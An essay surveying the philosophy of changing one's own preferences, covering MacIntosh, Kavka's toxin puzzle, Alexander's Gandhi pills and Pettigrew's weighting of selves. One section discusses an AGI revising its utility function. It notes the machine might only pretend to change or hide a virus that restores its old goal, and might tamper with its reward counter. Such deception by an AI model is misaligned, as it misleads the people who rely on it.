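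MacIntosh distinguishes the reason for acquiring a preference from the kind of preference acquired. The woman would acquire her liking for the papers as a means to a career, but the preference would be fundamental, because she would then like the papers for themselves. Having a fundamental preference is a drawback for her, but it can be an advantage when other people respond to what someone prefers.

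### When others respond to what one prefers

The police are holding Anna and Ben in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which is cooperating with the other, or confess, which is defecting. The table gives their utilities, with Anna's first.

| | Ben stays silent | Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anna stays silent | 30, 30 | 10, 40 |
| Anna confesses | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

Anna and Ben are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 10 more by confessing, whatever the other does, so they both confess and get 20 each. They would have got 30 each if both had stayed silent. Promising to stay silent doesn't help, because neither has any reason to keep the promise.

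Suppose each prisoner can see the other's preferences, and both can change their own before choosing whether to stay silent. MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Preference's Progress* that they should come to prefer cooperating with people who have the same sort of preferences, and that they would then stay silent because they want to.

It isn't enough for both of them to start liking joint silence best. Suppose Anna now gives 40 to joint silence, 30 to confessing while Ben stays silent, 20 to joint confession and 10 to staying silent alone. If she thinks Ben is as likely to confess as not, then

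EU(stay silent) = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25

EU(confess) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25

Anna has no reason to think Ben is more likely than that to stay silent, since he is just as unsure about her. If they chose in turn and in the open, Anna could stay silent first and Ben would follow, but they can't do this from separate cells.

MacIntosh therefore proposes a more elaborate ranking. Anna should most want to confess against anyone who always confesses, anyone who always stays silent, and anyone she expects to confess this time. Second, she should want joint silence. Third, she should want to stay silent with anyone whose top two preferences match hers, more than she wants to take advantage of him. If Ben has these preferences, Anna doesn't need to guess what he will do, because she now wants to stay silent with such a person for its own sake.

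MacIntosh identifies a suitable partner by two preferences that can be described without mentioning Anna's. This avoids circularity. If Anna and her partner each preferred to cooperate only if the other preferred to cooperate, neither would have a definite preference for the other to respond to.

Anna also has a reason to change whether or not Ben does. Here is what she would get, by her original ranking, with each kind of partner:

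| Anna's policy | Ben always confesses | Ben always stays silent | Ben has MacIntosh's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always confess | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Always stay silent | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Follow MacIntosh's preferences | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The new preferences never leave her worse off than confessing every time, and they leave her better off with a partner like herself.

Anna could get 40 from that partner too, if she confessed after he had decided to trust her. The philosopher David Gauthier thought a rational person would resist this temptation by adopting a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, and then acting on it even though she would still prefer to confess. MacIntosh objects that once Ben has made his choice, acting on the disposition only leaves Anna 10 worse off. The same reasoning that led her to adopt it would then lead her to drop it, and Ben could foresee this.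 If she changes her preferences instead, she has no such reason to change them back.

MacIntosh generalises this into a test. Let EU<sub>P</sub>(*X*) be the expected utility, judged by preferences *P*, of having preferences *X*. It is rational to keep *P* only if

EU<sub>P</sub>(*P*) ≥ EU<sub>P</sub>(*P*\*) for every alternative *P*\*

When Anna faces a Ben with MacIntosh's preferences, her original preferences fail the test by 20 to 30.

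The argument works only if Ben can see what she prefers. If she could pretend to have changed, she would get 40 when she fooled him and 20 when he saw through her. If the probability of fooling him is *f*, pretending has an expected payoff of 20 + 20*f*, which is more than 30 when *f* is above one half. So by her original ranking, she should pretend if she is good enough at it, and Ben should be wary of her. Most people are neither transparent nor perfectly opaque, which makes MacIntosh's solution less secure outside the example.

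Macintosh applies his test even when the change will leave someone dissatisfied. Suppose a boy wants as many of a neighbour's marbles as he can get. The neighbour is tired of guarding them and offers him five if he will come to hate marbles. The boy gets none if he refuses, but if he accepts, he will have five marbles he would rather be without. Macintosh thinks the boy should accept, because when he decides, he still prefers five marbles to none.

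The vegetarian objects now to the future the doctor offered, though she would like it when it came, whereas the boy likes his future now but will object to it when it comes. If they judge by their present preferences, she should refuse and he should accept. But this assumes that the boy wants to have the marbles even if he stops wanting them. If he wants them to play with, his preference is conditional on its own persistence, and five marbles he hates are worth nothing to him.

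### Deterrence and the toxin

Suppose a country's leader wants to minimize harm to everyone, including her enemies. A hostile state will attack unless it believes she would retaliate. But retaliation would save nobody once the missiles had landed, so she wouldn't order it, and the hostile state knows this.

MacIntosh argues that an agent facing a possible attack should come to prefer retaliating. In his example, an attack followed by retaliation causes 100 units of harm, 50 of them from the retaliation. The chance of an attack is 1% if she prefers retaliating and 100% if she doesn't.

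Expected harm with present preferences = 1 × 50 = 50

Expected harm with the new preference = 0.01 × 100 = 1

MacIntosh does the calculation differently but reaches the same conclusion. More generally, if the chance of an attack is *q* without the new preference and *p* with it, the agent should change if 100*p* is less than 50*q*. The new preference doubles the harm from an attack, so it has to more than halve the chance of one. The case for changing therefore depends on how accurately she can estimate the enemy's response.

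If the enemy attacks anyway, her preference for retaliating has failed to deter the attack, but she still won't want to drop it. She now wants to retaliate for its own sake, and going back to her old preference would stop her. MacIntosh doesn't think she is just acting on a stray impulse, because her whole ranking has changed and retaliation now comes first after an attack.

He does limit the damage by saying she should prefer to retaliate only against attackers whom her readiness could have deterred. If she learns that the enemy's missiles were on a timer that nobody could stop, she can spare its cities without weakening her deterrent, since no threat would have prevented the launch. But if the enemy could have been deterred and took the risk anyway, she will still kill people for no benefit that her earlier self would recognise.

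*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a less gruesome problem of the same kind. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money.

By the afternoon, drinking would only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. *On the Rationalist* (2009) reports that Kavka concluded you can't form the intention and therefore can't win the money.

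MacIntosh answers that you should come to prefer drinking the toxin. Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and avoiding the illness is worth 5. With that preference, you would win the money and drink the toxin, for a net gain of 95, instead of getting nothing. Your present preferences rank winning the money without drinking the toxin even higher, but someone who planned to do that wouldn't intend to drink.

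You would need to prefer only the nausea that you had to intend in order to win the million, not nausea in general. This may seem arbitrary, because one bout of nausea feels much like another. MacIntosh replies that people can care about the whole situation a sensation is part of, as a martyr may prefer to suffer if it is for other people. You can prefer to go through with the illness and still find it unpleasant. That makes the change coherent, but it doesn't show that you could make it by midnight.

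### The wrong kind of reason

Many philosophers would say that the million dollars is the wrong kind of reason to want to drink. The money makes *wanting* to drink useful, but it isn't a reason to drink. Similarly, if someone offers you money to believe that it is raining, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no evidence of rain.

MacIntosh accepts that a belief held for money is irrational, since beliefs should follow the evidence. But he doesn't think a fundamental preference has to meet any comparable standard. A person may have been born liking chocolate. If she needs no reason to have that liking, he argues, the usefulness of replacing it can be a good enough reason to do so.

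Changing a preference to serve one's other preferences works better for tastes than for values. Someone who comes to enjoy foreign policy papers hasn't misjudged them. But the leader who hates harm thinks that the enemy's civilians matter, and the usefulness of retaliating doesn't make them matter less. If she thinks her preference reflects a fact about what is worth wanting, she will regard changing it as a mistake, even if the change is useful.

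MacIntosh considers the objection that a good argument for preferring retaliation should lead the leader only to prefer *having* that preference, and not to prefer retaliation itself. He replies that in these unusual situations, showing that a preference is worth having also shows that its object is worth preferring. This seems hasty, because retaliating won't prevent a war, even though being ready to retaliate may.

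Kavka also asked MacIntosh why it should matter to anyone whether such a preference was satisfied. If a person has it only because it served an earlier preference, and the same may be true of that one, nothing seems to justify the series as a whole. MacIntosh answers that to have a fundamental preference for something just is for it to matter to you. The first preferences in the series need no justification, and the later ones matter to the person once she has them, whatever led her to acquire them. This explains how she could care about retaliating, but leaves open whether she would be wrong to.

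His better reply is that even if people can't come to want something just by seeing that wanting it would benefit them, they may be able to *cause* themselves to want it. The future diplomat can't decide to find treaties fascinating, but she can start with the ones about a country she loves and read them with a friend who finds them funny. She has an ordinary reason, of the right kind, to do things that will change her. MacIntosh's own example is a teenager who wants his classmates to accept him and learns that they will only if he stops caring about their approval. He can't stop caring at will, but he may stop as he grows up.

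The distinction matters most when time is short. If it took months of conditioning to acquire the preference for the toxin, you would miss the midnight deadline. The leader has more time to change her preferences, or she could hand the decision to an officer who already wants revenge.

Kavka agreed that it might be rational to arrange such a change, but he regarded the result as corruption, because the leader would be turning herself into someone who acts wrongly by her present standards. MacIntosh replies that she makes the change because of those standards. Both can be right, since the change is the best choice open to her by her present ranking, yet it will dispose her to do something she now condemns. The objection about the wrong kind of reason counts against wanting something at will, but not against her reason to take a pill that would change what she wants.

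### An agent that resists blackmail

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial general intelligence could gain in a similar way by changing its utility function. For this to work, other agents must be able to affect how well it does and to observe its utility function at least in part. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have little to gain, because it wouldn't need to worry about how others treated it.

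One of their examples is blackmail. Suppose a machine cares only about paperclips and has 100 of them. A blackmailer threatens to destroy 50 unless it hands over 20. The machine will pay, since 80 is more than 50, and anyone who can read its utility function knows this. So it publicly changes its utility function to subtract 40 if it gives in. Paying would now be worth 80 − 40 = 40, while refusing would still be worth 50. Blackmailers who want paperclips, and gain nothing from destroying them, will leave the machine alone.

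By its original utility function, the machine now expects to keep all 100 paperclips. But some blackmailers may be spiteful or badly informed and make the threat anyway. If the probability that one does so and carries it out is *s*, the machine expects 100 − 50*s* paperclips, which is better than 80 if *s* is below 40%.

Miller and colleagues argue that the better policy includes changing the machine's utility function, not just refusing to pay. The blackmailer responds to that function, so a machine that kept its old one, and would still rather pay, can't get the same response.

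Deciding what counts as blackmail is harder. When two agents must divide $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will both get nothing. Miller and colleagues point out that this demand looks a lot like blackmail, whereas a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays is engaging in ordinary trade. A machine with too broad a penalty might refuse to buy anything.

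They also describe a change that exploits the machine's enemies. It could make itself hate green paperclips and let everyone know. Hostile agents would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would add to the total. Like the boy with the marbles, the later machine would be dismayed by an outcome that its earlier self had wanted.

The machine therefore has the same motive to pretend as Anna did. It would do better by its original utility function if it kept that function and others merely believed it had changed. It might even make a real change but hide a virus in its code to restore its old goal later. The changed machine wouldn't want its old goal back, so it would have to use resources to search itself for the virus. Its partners would also worry about a hidden virus, which makes the change less valuable.

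Even a sincere change can lead to trouble later. Suppose the paperclip machine forms an alliance with a machine that wants only thumbtacks, and they agree to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Each expects the deal to serve its original goal. Then they meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They expect that war would leave them with 40 of each item, and that surrender would produce 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips.

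Value of war = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 40

Value of surrender = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100

They surrender. Each change was an improvement by the utility function the machine had at the time, but the machine began by wanting only paperclips and now hates them. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have added a clause to the first change, ruling out any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack machine may not trust a partner whose original goal still has so much influence over what it will become.

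### Gandhi and the series of small pills

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) describes how a person could go wrong in this way. Gandhi refuses to take a pill that would make him a murderer, even for a million dollars. Someone then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and the money could save lives. The person then offers him another pill on the same terms.

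Suppose the good he can do with each million is worth 1 unit to him. He hardly minds a tiny loss of reluctance but minds a large one very much, so he puts the cost of *n* pills at *n*²/10. By his original ranking,

Value of *n* pills = *n* − *n*²/10

| Pills taken | Value by Gandhi's original ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | −20 |
| 100 | −900 |

Gandhi's best plan is to take five pills and stop. But after five pills, he has only 95% of his original reluctance. If he then uses the same formula and measures losses from his current level of reluctance, the sixth pill is worth 0.9 to him, just as the first was, and he would like to take five more. The same thing happens at 90%. Each pill is worth 0.9 to him when he takes it, and after a hundred pills he has no reluctance left.

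Each of the hundred gains belongs to a different ranking, so we can't add them up and conclude that the series was worth 90. By the ranking Gandhi had when he started, the whole series is a catastrophe, and so is any long stretch of it.

If Gandhi foresees all this and can't stop himself later, his choice is between taking no pills and taking a hundred, and he should take none. A realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would refuse for this reason. But by refusing, Gandhi gives up the 2.5 units he could have had from the first five pills.

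Alexander's solution is a fixed limit. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or hand his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. With the numbers above, Gandhi at 95% expects to gain at most 2.5 from going on, so he must value what he would lose at more than that. He must also still care about losing it after taking the pills. An oath might work, because the pills don't affect his honesty. A threat to give the money to an arms dealer would deter him less with each pill.

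The limit is somewhat arbitrary. The man at 95% would be happy to set a new one at 90%, and could give the same reasons for it. Alexander therefore recommends choosing a Schelling point, a place that stands out enough for people to treat it as a dividing line. His example is playing a computer game late at night. Ten more minutes always seem harmless, so he does better to decide early in the evening to stop at midnight, and to regard playing until 12:10 as the start of playing until dawn.

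A limit can also be a mistake. If Gandhi learned after three pills that he had badly underestimated their effect, he should stop at three. And if someone's preferences are changing because she is learning something, a rule made in advance may stop her from learning it.

### Whether the old preference was ever one's own

Some people think these cases are impossible as described, because an agent's utility function is supposed to sum up everything it wants. If the agent wants to change the function, they say, it must want something the function leaves out, so that function was never really the agent's utility function.

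The paperclip machine is a counterexample to the claim. It wants only paperclips, and it adds the penalty to its utility function because this will leave it with more of them. It needs no other want to have a reason for the change. Anna, likewise, changes because she wants less time in jail. The claim is wrong because an agent can have a use for a different preference without being dissatisfied with the one it has.

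The claim is right about some other cases. If a machine that seems to want paperclips tampers with its internal counter instead of making them, as Omohundro's chess robot might tamper with its own, Miller and colleagues think we should conclude that it wanted a high number on the counter all along. A woman who says she wants to be a diplomat, but would gladly take a pill that ended her ambition, may also have been wrong about what she wanted, or she may want the career and wish she didn't, like the unwilling addict. So a wish to change is sometimes evidence that we have misdescribed a preference, depending on what the change is for.

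Anna wouldn't have cooperated with Ben if she had kept her original preferences, and she would have had no reason to change them if he couldn't see them. Someone could defend the claim by saying that her real utility function never changed and always included a wish to cooperate with people like Ben, but that account can't explain why it mattered that he could see her preferences.

A related worry is that a person *is* her preferences, so changing them would make her somebody else. Macintosh answers that people can survive a change in their preferences, just as they can survive a change in their beliefs. If new evidence changes someone's mind, we don't think another person has taken her place. He thinks she also survives if she acquires a new preference because it serves her old ones, but perhaps not if someone wipes her brain and installs new values against her will.

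Whether Gandhi would still be the same person after a hundred pills is less clear, since he chose each one for a reason. But the original Gandhi doesn't need to settle this, because the victims would die whether or not the murderer was still him. The boy who wants marbles has more reason to care, because he wants to have the marbles himself.

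## Choosing when the choice will change what one wants

Anna, Gandhi and the boy with the marbles all judged a change by the preferences they had before it. Judging this way is less obviously right when someone is choosing a whole way of life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. As a parent he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike. But he has seen friends have children and come to value time with the child more than time with him. If he adopted, his own preferences would probably change in the same way.

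Other big choices can also change people's values. A police recruit who likes to direct her own work may come to value conformity, as her colleagues do. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an essay for general readers on Open for Debate, cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. These people can't decide separately whether to change, because the change comes with the outcome they choose.

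### Choosing by one's present preferences

The vegetarian judged the doctor's offer by what she cared about when he made it, and a would-be parent could judge having a child the same way. Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman shows the appeal of this approach. The nobleman is young and will inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants who work it, but he expects to lose his ideals as he gets older. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to.

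The nobleman can't refuse to grow older, but he can limit the effect of his later preferences. His wish to help the peasants doesn't depend on his continuing to have it, since they will need the land just as much when he has stopped caring about them. Pettigrew describes a modern version without the wife. Fernando's pension scheme will give 10% of his pension to effective charities if he signs an irreversible agreement. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign.

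We may side with the young nobleman because we share his ideals. Suppose another young nobleman despises peasants, expects to grow kinder with age, and signs a document that will keep their rents high forever. He acts on his present preferences just as consistently, but few people would admire him for it.

The older nobleman may also have a complaint, because he will have to live without the land. Parfit has the young man tell his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think he no longer exists. When the older man asks for the land back, she may feel that only the young man could have released her from her promise, even though the older man is still her husband.

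We also wouldn't want people to bind themselves in everything. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines wanting to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that by half past one he will wish he hadn't. An app that logs him off after five minutes is obviously a good idea. On a theory called resolute choice, he wouldn't need the app, because he would pick the plan he likes best at one o'clock and follow it. Pettigrew objects that someone who could make a plan for his whole life would have to stick to it, and could never act on a new preference.

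Someone who chooses by present preferences doesn't have to accept resolute choice. At fifty, the nobleman may choose by the preferences he has then, if his younger self has left him any choice. On this view, the young man may bind his older self, who may still escape if he can.

The view also allows for changes of taste. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and get a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably wouldn't enjoy it then, so on this view he may turn it down.

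The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing choices that will change what they want should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. This works well for Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about fun, as his friend Gail does, so he should spend more time with Gail. Pettigrew objects that these second-order preferences change too. A new parent will usually be glad to have a parent's preferences, so we would still have to decide whether to go by her earlier or her later second-order preferences. Someone who judges by her present ranking will use the second-order preferences she has now, which are just part of that ranking.

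On this view, a person should refuse a foreseen change in her preferences if it would lead to something she now ranks lower, but not merely because her preferences would change. A woman may already think that a life spent loving a child would be better than the one she has, even though on any given Friday she would rather see her friends. She can then decide to adopt based on her current preferences alone.

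### Choosing by one's later preferences

The doctor thought the vegetarian should go by what she would want after the pill. His advice is more plausible for someone deciding whether to take up a career or start a family, because that person will live with the result for decades and will have her later preferences for most of that time. If she will spend thirty years as a contented police officer, it may seem odd to let a month of doubts at twenty-two stop her.

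A person cannot always follow the rule of choosing whatever she will prefer once she has chosen it. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) discusses a case in which you are thinking of getting married. If you marry, you will prefer being single, and if you stay single, you will prefer being married. One of Pettigrew's characters has the same problem with a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

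Bykvist's answer is that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. How you would have felt about a life that you never led is irrelevant. Suppose that these are your later utilities, and that we can put them on one scale:

| | Value you give married life | Value you give single life |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | 6 | 8 |
| If you stay single | 5 | 3 |

The right comparison is between the 6 you would give married life while married and the 3 you would give single life while single. Marrying is therefore the right choice, even though you would then rate single life higher, at 8. That 8 is irrelevant because you would not feel that way about single life if you were living it.

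A married person's comparison can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a life is good for you if you rate it above 4 and bad for you if you rate it below 4. Then marriage would be good for you and single life bad. But once married, you would prefer the single life. If your preferences settled which life was better for you, a bad life would be better for you than a good one. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns that we risk incoherence if we accept both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us.

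By Bykvist's standard, it is prudent, or in the vegetarian's own interest, to take the pill if she would be even slightly more satisfied with her life as a meat-eater than she is now. (Whether being more satisfied would make her better off is a separate question.) Bykvist could accept this and still think she should refuse the pill for the sake of the cattle. Similarly, the young nobleman wasn't trying to be prudent, even if it might be prudent for him to keep his land.

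### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often choose something because they expect to be glad they did. If someone can't choose between going for a run and watching a film, "I'll be glad I did it" sounds like a good reason to run. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman pointed out cases where the same reasoning seems terrible, and tried to explain the difference.

Pettigrew gives an example like hers. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who won't be at risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she will prefer having had that child to having had any other. Even so, she clearly ought to wait.

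Deborah's later gladness is reasonable, because loving a child is a good reason to be glad that this particular child exists. But she doesn't have that reason before she conceives, because there is no child yet for her to love. She can only foresee that she will have it.

Pettigrew thinks the reasoning is flawed even in the case of the run, for two reasons. The first is that it ignores what the person wants now. Suppose you can read either a spy thriller or a romance, and you will be glad you read whichever one you pick. If you would much rather read the romance today, you should read it.

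The rule that you should choose what you will later be glad you chose compares the wrong later attitudes. Suppose you don't mind now whether you read a bleak book or a frothy one. If you read the bleak book, you would then rate it 2 and the frothy one 1. If you read the frothy book, you would then rate it 9 and the bleak one 4. You would be glad of either choice, but you should read the frothy book, because you would rate it 9 after reading it and would rate the bleak book only 2 after reading that.

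The right choice can be one you know you will later wish you had made differently. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get lemon sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and then you get chocolate ice cream. Either way you will prefer chocolate to lemon, so if you choose the first menu you will wish you had the chocolate. You should still choose it, because you will love your dessert.

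Pettigrew assumes that Deborah would value either child equally once she had it. Her later attitudes therefore favor neither choice, and her present preference for a child without the risk decides between them. But if she would become more attached to the child with the illness, perhaps because she would worry about it more, Bykvist's comparison would make it prudent for her to conceive at once. Her greater attachment seems a bad reason to do so, given what will happen to the child at forty.

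People who influence someone's choice can also cause that person to approve of it later. Pettigrew imagines a government that covertly pushes him into adopting a child, using subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. By the time he finds out, he loves the child and is glad he adopted. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, a way of presenting options to influence a choice, is acceptable if people approve of it by their own judgement. The government passes this test, but Pettigrew thinks it has still violated his autonomy. In a later paper on nudges, he looks for a better test that accounts for changes in people's values.

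The doctor would pass the same test, since the vegetarian would thank him after taking the pill. If later approval were enough to justify a change, she would have grounds to refuse one only if it failed to make her approve of it.

### Giving weight to every self

Pettigrew rejects both views. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and thinks the present self has to decide on behalf of the whole group. If option *a* has a certain outcome, its value is a weighted average:

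*V*(*a*) = α<sub>past</sub>*U*<sub>past</sub>(*a*) + α<sub>present</sub>*U*<sub>present</sub>(*a*) + α<sub>future</sub>*U*<sub>future</sub>(*a*)

The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *U*<sub>future</sub>(*a*) is the utility that the later self would give to *a* if the person chose *a*, so Pettigrew, like Bykvist, ignores later opinions of lives not led. If the outcome is uncertain, the person works out this average for each possible state of the world *s* and multiplies it by the probability she now gives that state:

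*V*(*a*) = Σ<sub>s</sub> *P*(*s*) Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>s,i</sub> *U*<sub>s,i</sub>(*a*)

Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but uses only the present self's probabilities. All the selves want accurate beliefs, and the present self can already take into account what she knows about the others' beliefs. They have no such shared goal for utilities, so a later self could fairly complain if the present self used only her own.

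Suppose Clara has a close group of friends, helps to run an evening club, and is deciding whether to adopt.

| | Past self | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Don't adopt | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her later self 0.3, then

*V*(adopt) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5

*V*(don't adopt) = 6

So she shouldn't adopt. If she moves 0.2 of the weight from her present self to her later self, the result is different:

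*V*(adopt) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7

With these utilities, she should adopt if her later self has a weight above (6 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.4. Pettigrew does a similar calculation for Aneri, who can join the police or work in conservation. Her past and present selves assign police work a utility of 2, and all her selves assign conservation 6. As a police officer, she would assign police work 18. She should join the police if her later self has a weight above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2) = 0.25.

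### How much each self should count

In his essay for Open for Debate, Pettigrew bases the weights on something like moral duty. The present self owes some weight to future selves because her decisions affect them, and to past selves if she benefits from sacrifices they made. A woman who spent years hoping to be a musician, and now wants to study physics, might owe something to her younger self if that girl practised every evening, and presumably less if she only daydreamed about being in a band.

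Pettigrew also thinks a person may give less weight to selves who are distant in time, because they share fewer of her memories and beliefs, and to selves whose values are far from hers. He uses Fernando's pension to show why distance in time isn't enough. Suppose Fernando now gives donating 6 and keeping the money 4. His retired self will give donating 2 and keeping the money *L*. If the retired self has a fixed weight of 0.2 and we leave out past selves, then

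*V*(donate) = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2

*V*(keep) = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × *L* = 3.2 + 0.2*L*

When *L* is above 10, Fernando should keep the money, but he would then be giving in to his retired self just because that self was so greedy. Pettigrew avoids this by giving the retired self less weight as his values become more extreme. Suppose the present self gets *L* times as much weight as the retired self. Donating then scores 6*L* + 2 and keeping the money scores 4*L* + *L* = 5*L*, so Fernando should donate however large *L* is.

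But the same weighting would be bad for Clara. If *L* is now the utility that she would give to being a parent, and we again leave out the past, adopting is worth

(2*L* + *L*)/(*L* + 1) = 3*L*/(*L* + 1)

This is always less than 3, while not adopting is worth 6, so under this formula Clara should not adopt, however much she would come to love the child. Pettigrew doesn't propose this exact formula, and a gentler one would give her later love more weight. But it might also let a sufficiently greedy retired self get his way again. To treat the two cases differently, we seem to need to judge that love for a child deserves more respect than a retired man's wish to keep his money.

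Pettigrew admits that duties to other selves don't determine exactly how much weight each self gets, so Clara could be reasonable whether she adopts or not. The vegetarian could usually refuse the pill, since her later self's values would be far from her own. But if she gave that self enough weight, she should take it.

Taking an average seems wrong in the vegetarian's case because the animals' suffering counts only as much as her various selves care about it. Likewise, if the young nobleman gives his middle-aged self enough weight, he should keep the land, even though the peasants need it as much as before. An average seems fairer when the choice mainly affects the person's own life, as Clara's choice between friends and family does, though the child's interests matter too.

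### Putting the selves on one scale

Clara's 12 and her 6 are on different scales, like the vegetarian's utilities before and after the pill. One way to match the scales is to look for something that matters equally to both selves. Suppose that the difference between a good night's sleep and a sleepless night is worth 2 units on her present scale and 3 on the scale she would use as a parent, and that the two scales have the same zero. If sleep matters equally to both selves, we should divide the parent's utilities by 1.5, and her 12 becomes 8. With the second set of weights, adopting is then worth

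0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5

This method implies that Clara shouldn't adopt, but it assumes that sleep will matter just as much to her after she becomes a parent, which many parents would dispute.

Pettigrew also discusses the Zero-One Rule, which assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. This needs no common reference point, but it treats a mild preference as being as strong as a passionate one if each is between a self's worst and best outcomes.

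Averaging has a further problem, which Pettigrew illustrates with two friends. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which both value at 0. The film may be about the president or about politics in the city. Maura would give the first kind of film 3 and the second −5, and she is 75% sure that it is the first kind. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure that it is the second kind. Each therefore expects to enjoy going:

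0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

If we describe the outcome simply as seeing *Washington*, they should go, since both assign it a utility of 1. But if we describe the two possible films separately, each film has an average utility of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so they should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that the same problem can arise when one person chooses for several selves, for example if how much she likes having an introverted or extroverted child will change with her beliefs about which kind she has. He argues that the problem can be solved. An obvious remedy is to use the most detailed description of the outcomes, but someone deciding whether to have a child can rarely give one.

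Economists have used a similar weighting to describe how people actually choose. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by B. Douglas Bernheim and his co-authors, models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Such a person evaluates a future outcome partly by her current worldview and partly by the one she expects to have, and the balance depends on a trait called mindset flexibility. If two people were considering the same move abroad, the more flexible one would judge it more by the outlook she expects to have there, and might go while the other stayed. The weights in this model describe what a person is like, whereas Pettigrew's depend partly on what her selves owe each other. Knowing that someone is inflexible would help us predict that she will refuse a change, but it wouldn't show that she is right to refuse.

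### Not knowing what the new life is like

All these calculations assume that Clara can predict how she will feel about being a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul denies that people can do this in the way they would like to. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it already. They drink only animal blood, love their new lives, and tell you that no human can understand what it is like. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because you can't imagine being a vampire. Your friends' enthusiasm may not help much either, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

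She thinks some ordinary choices are like this. Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent Asian fruit, can't choose between durian and pineapple by comparing their tastes. This problem is minor when choosing a fruit, but it matters much more when a person who has always been deaf considers a cochlear implant or someone considers having a first child, because these experiences can also change what the person cares about. She concludes that people should make such choices by asking whether they want to discover who they will become.

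This casts doubt on Clara's present ranking as well as her later one. If she doesn't know what being a parent is like, her 2 may be as unreliable as her 12. So she can't refuse just because she is sure she would hate it, any more than she can accept because her friends with children are happy.

Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, replies that people often know enough to choose rationally without knowing exactly how an experience feels. Someone who has never been mauled by a shark can rationally prefer not to be. Would-be parents know a good deal about what raising children requires, and they can spend time with other people's children. They may also base their choice on something other than how parenthood feels, such as whether they want to give someone life.

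Pettigrew's reply is to treat the unknown utility as one more thing to be uncertain about. Suppose Clara thinks she would give being a parent either 12 or 4, and that the probability of 12 is *p*. With the second set of weights and the original scale,

*V*(adopt) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (12*p* + 4(1 − *p*)) = 3 + 4*p*

This is more than 6 if *p* is above 0.75. Clara can estimate *p* by talking to parents who used to be like her, even if none of them can tell her what being a parent will be like.

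L. A. Paul accepts that people can decide this way, but finds it unsatisfying. Clara wants to choose her future from her own point of view, and this method treats her as one more case in a survey. Friedman doesn't see why deciding this way should be alienating. If Clara badly wants a child, the choice is hers whether the desire came from imagining parenthood, meeting a nephew or reading statistics.

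In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) argues that experiences we can't know about beforehand are very rare and don't threaten ordinary theories of rational choice. She is more interested in people who change by choosing, such as a plastic surgeon who gives up her Hollywood life to volunteer in a war zone. Chang thinks that committing oneself to an option can, within limits, create a new reason for it. So Clara may not have to find out which self is right. She could commit herself to the child, or to her friends and the club, and her commitment would help make her choice reasonable.

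The vegetarian's ignorance matters less than Clara's, because the vegetarian has eaten beef before and objects to eating it because of the cattle. L. A. Paul's objection is strongest when a person is choosing mainly for the sake of the experience, and many people who think about having children aren't choosing mainly for that reason.

### Whether the later self is a better judge

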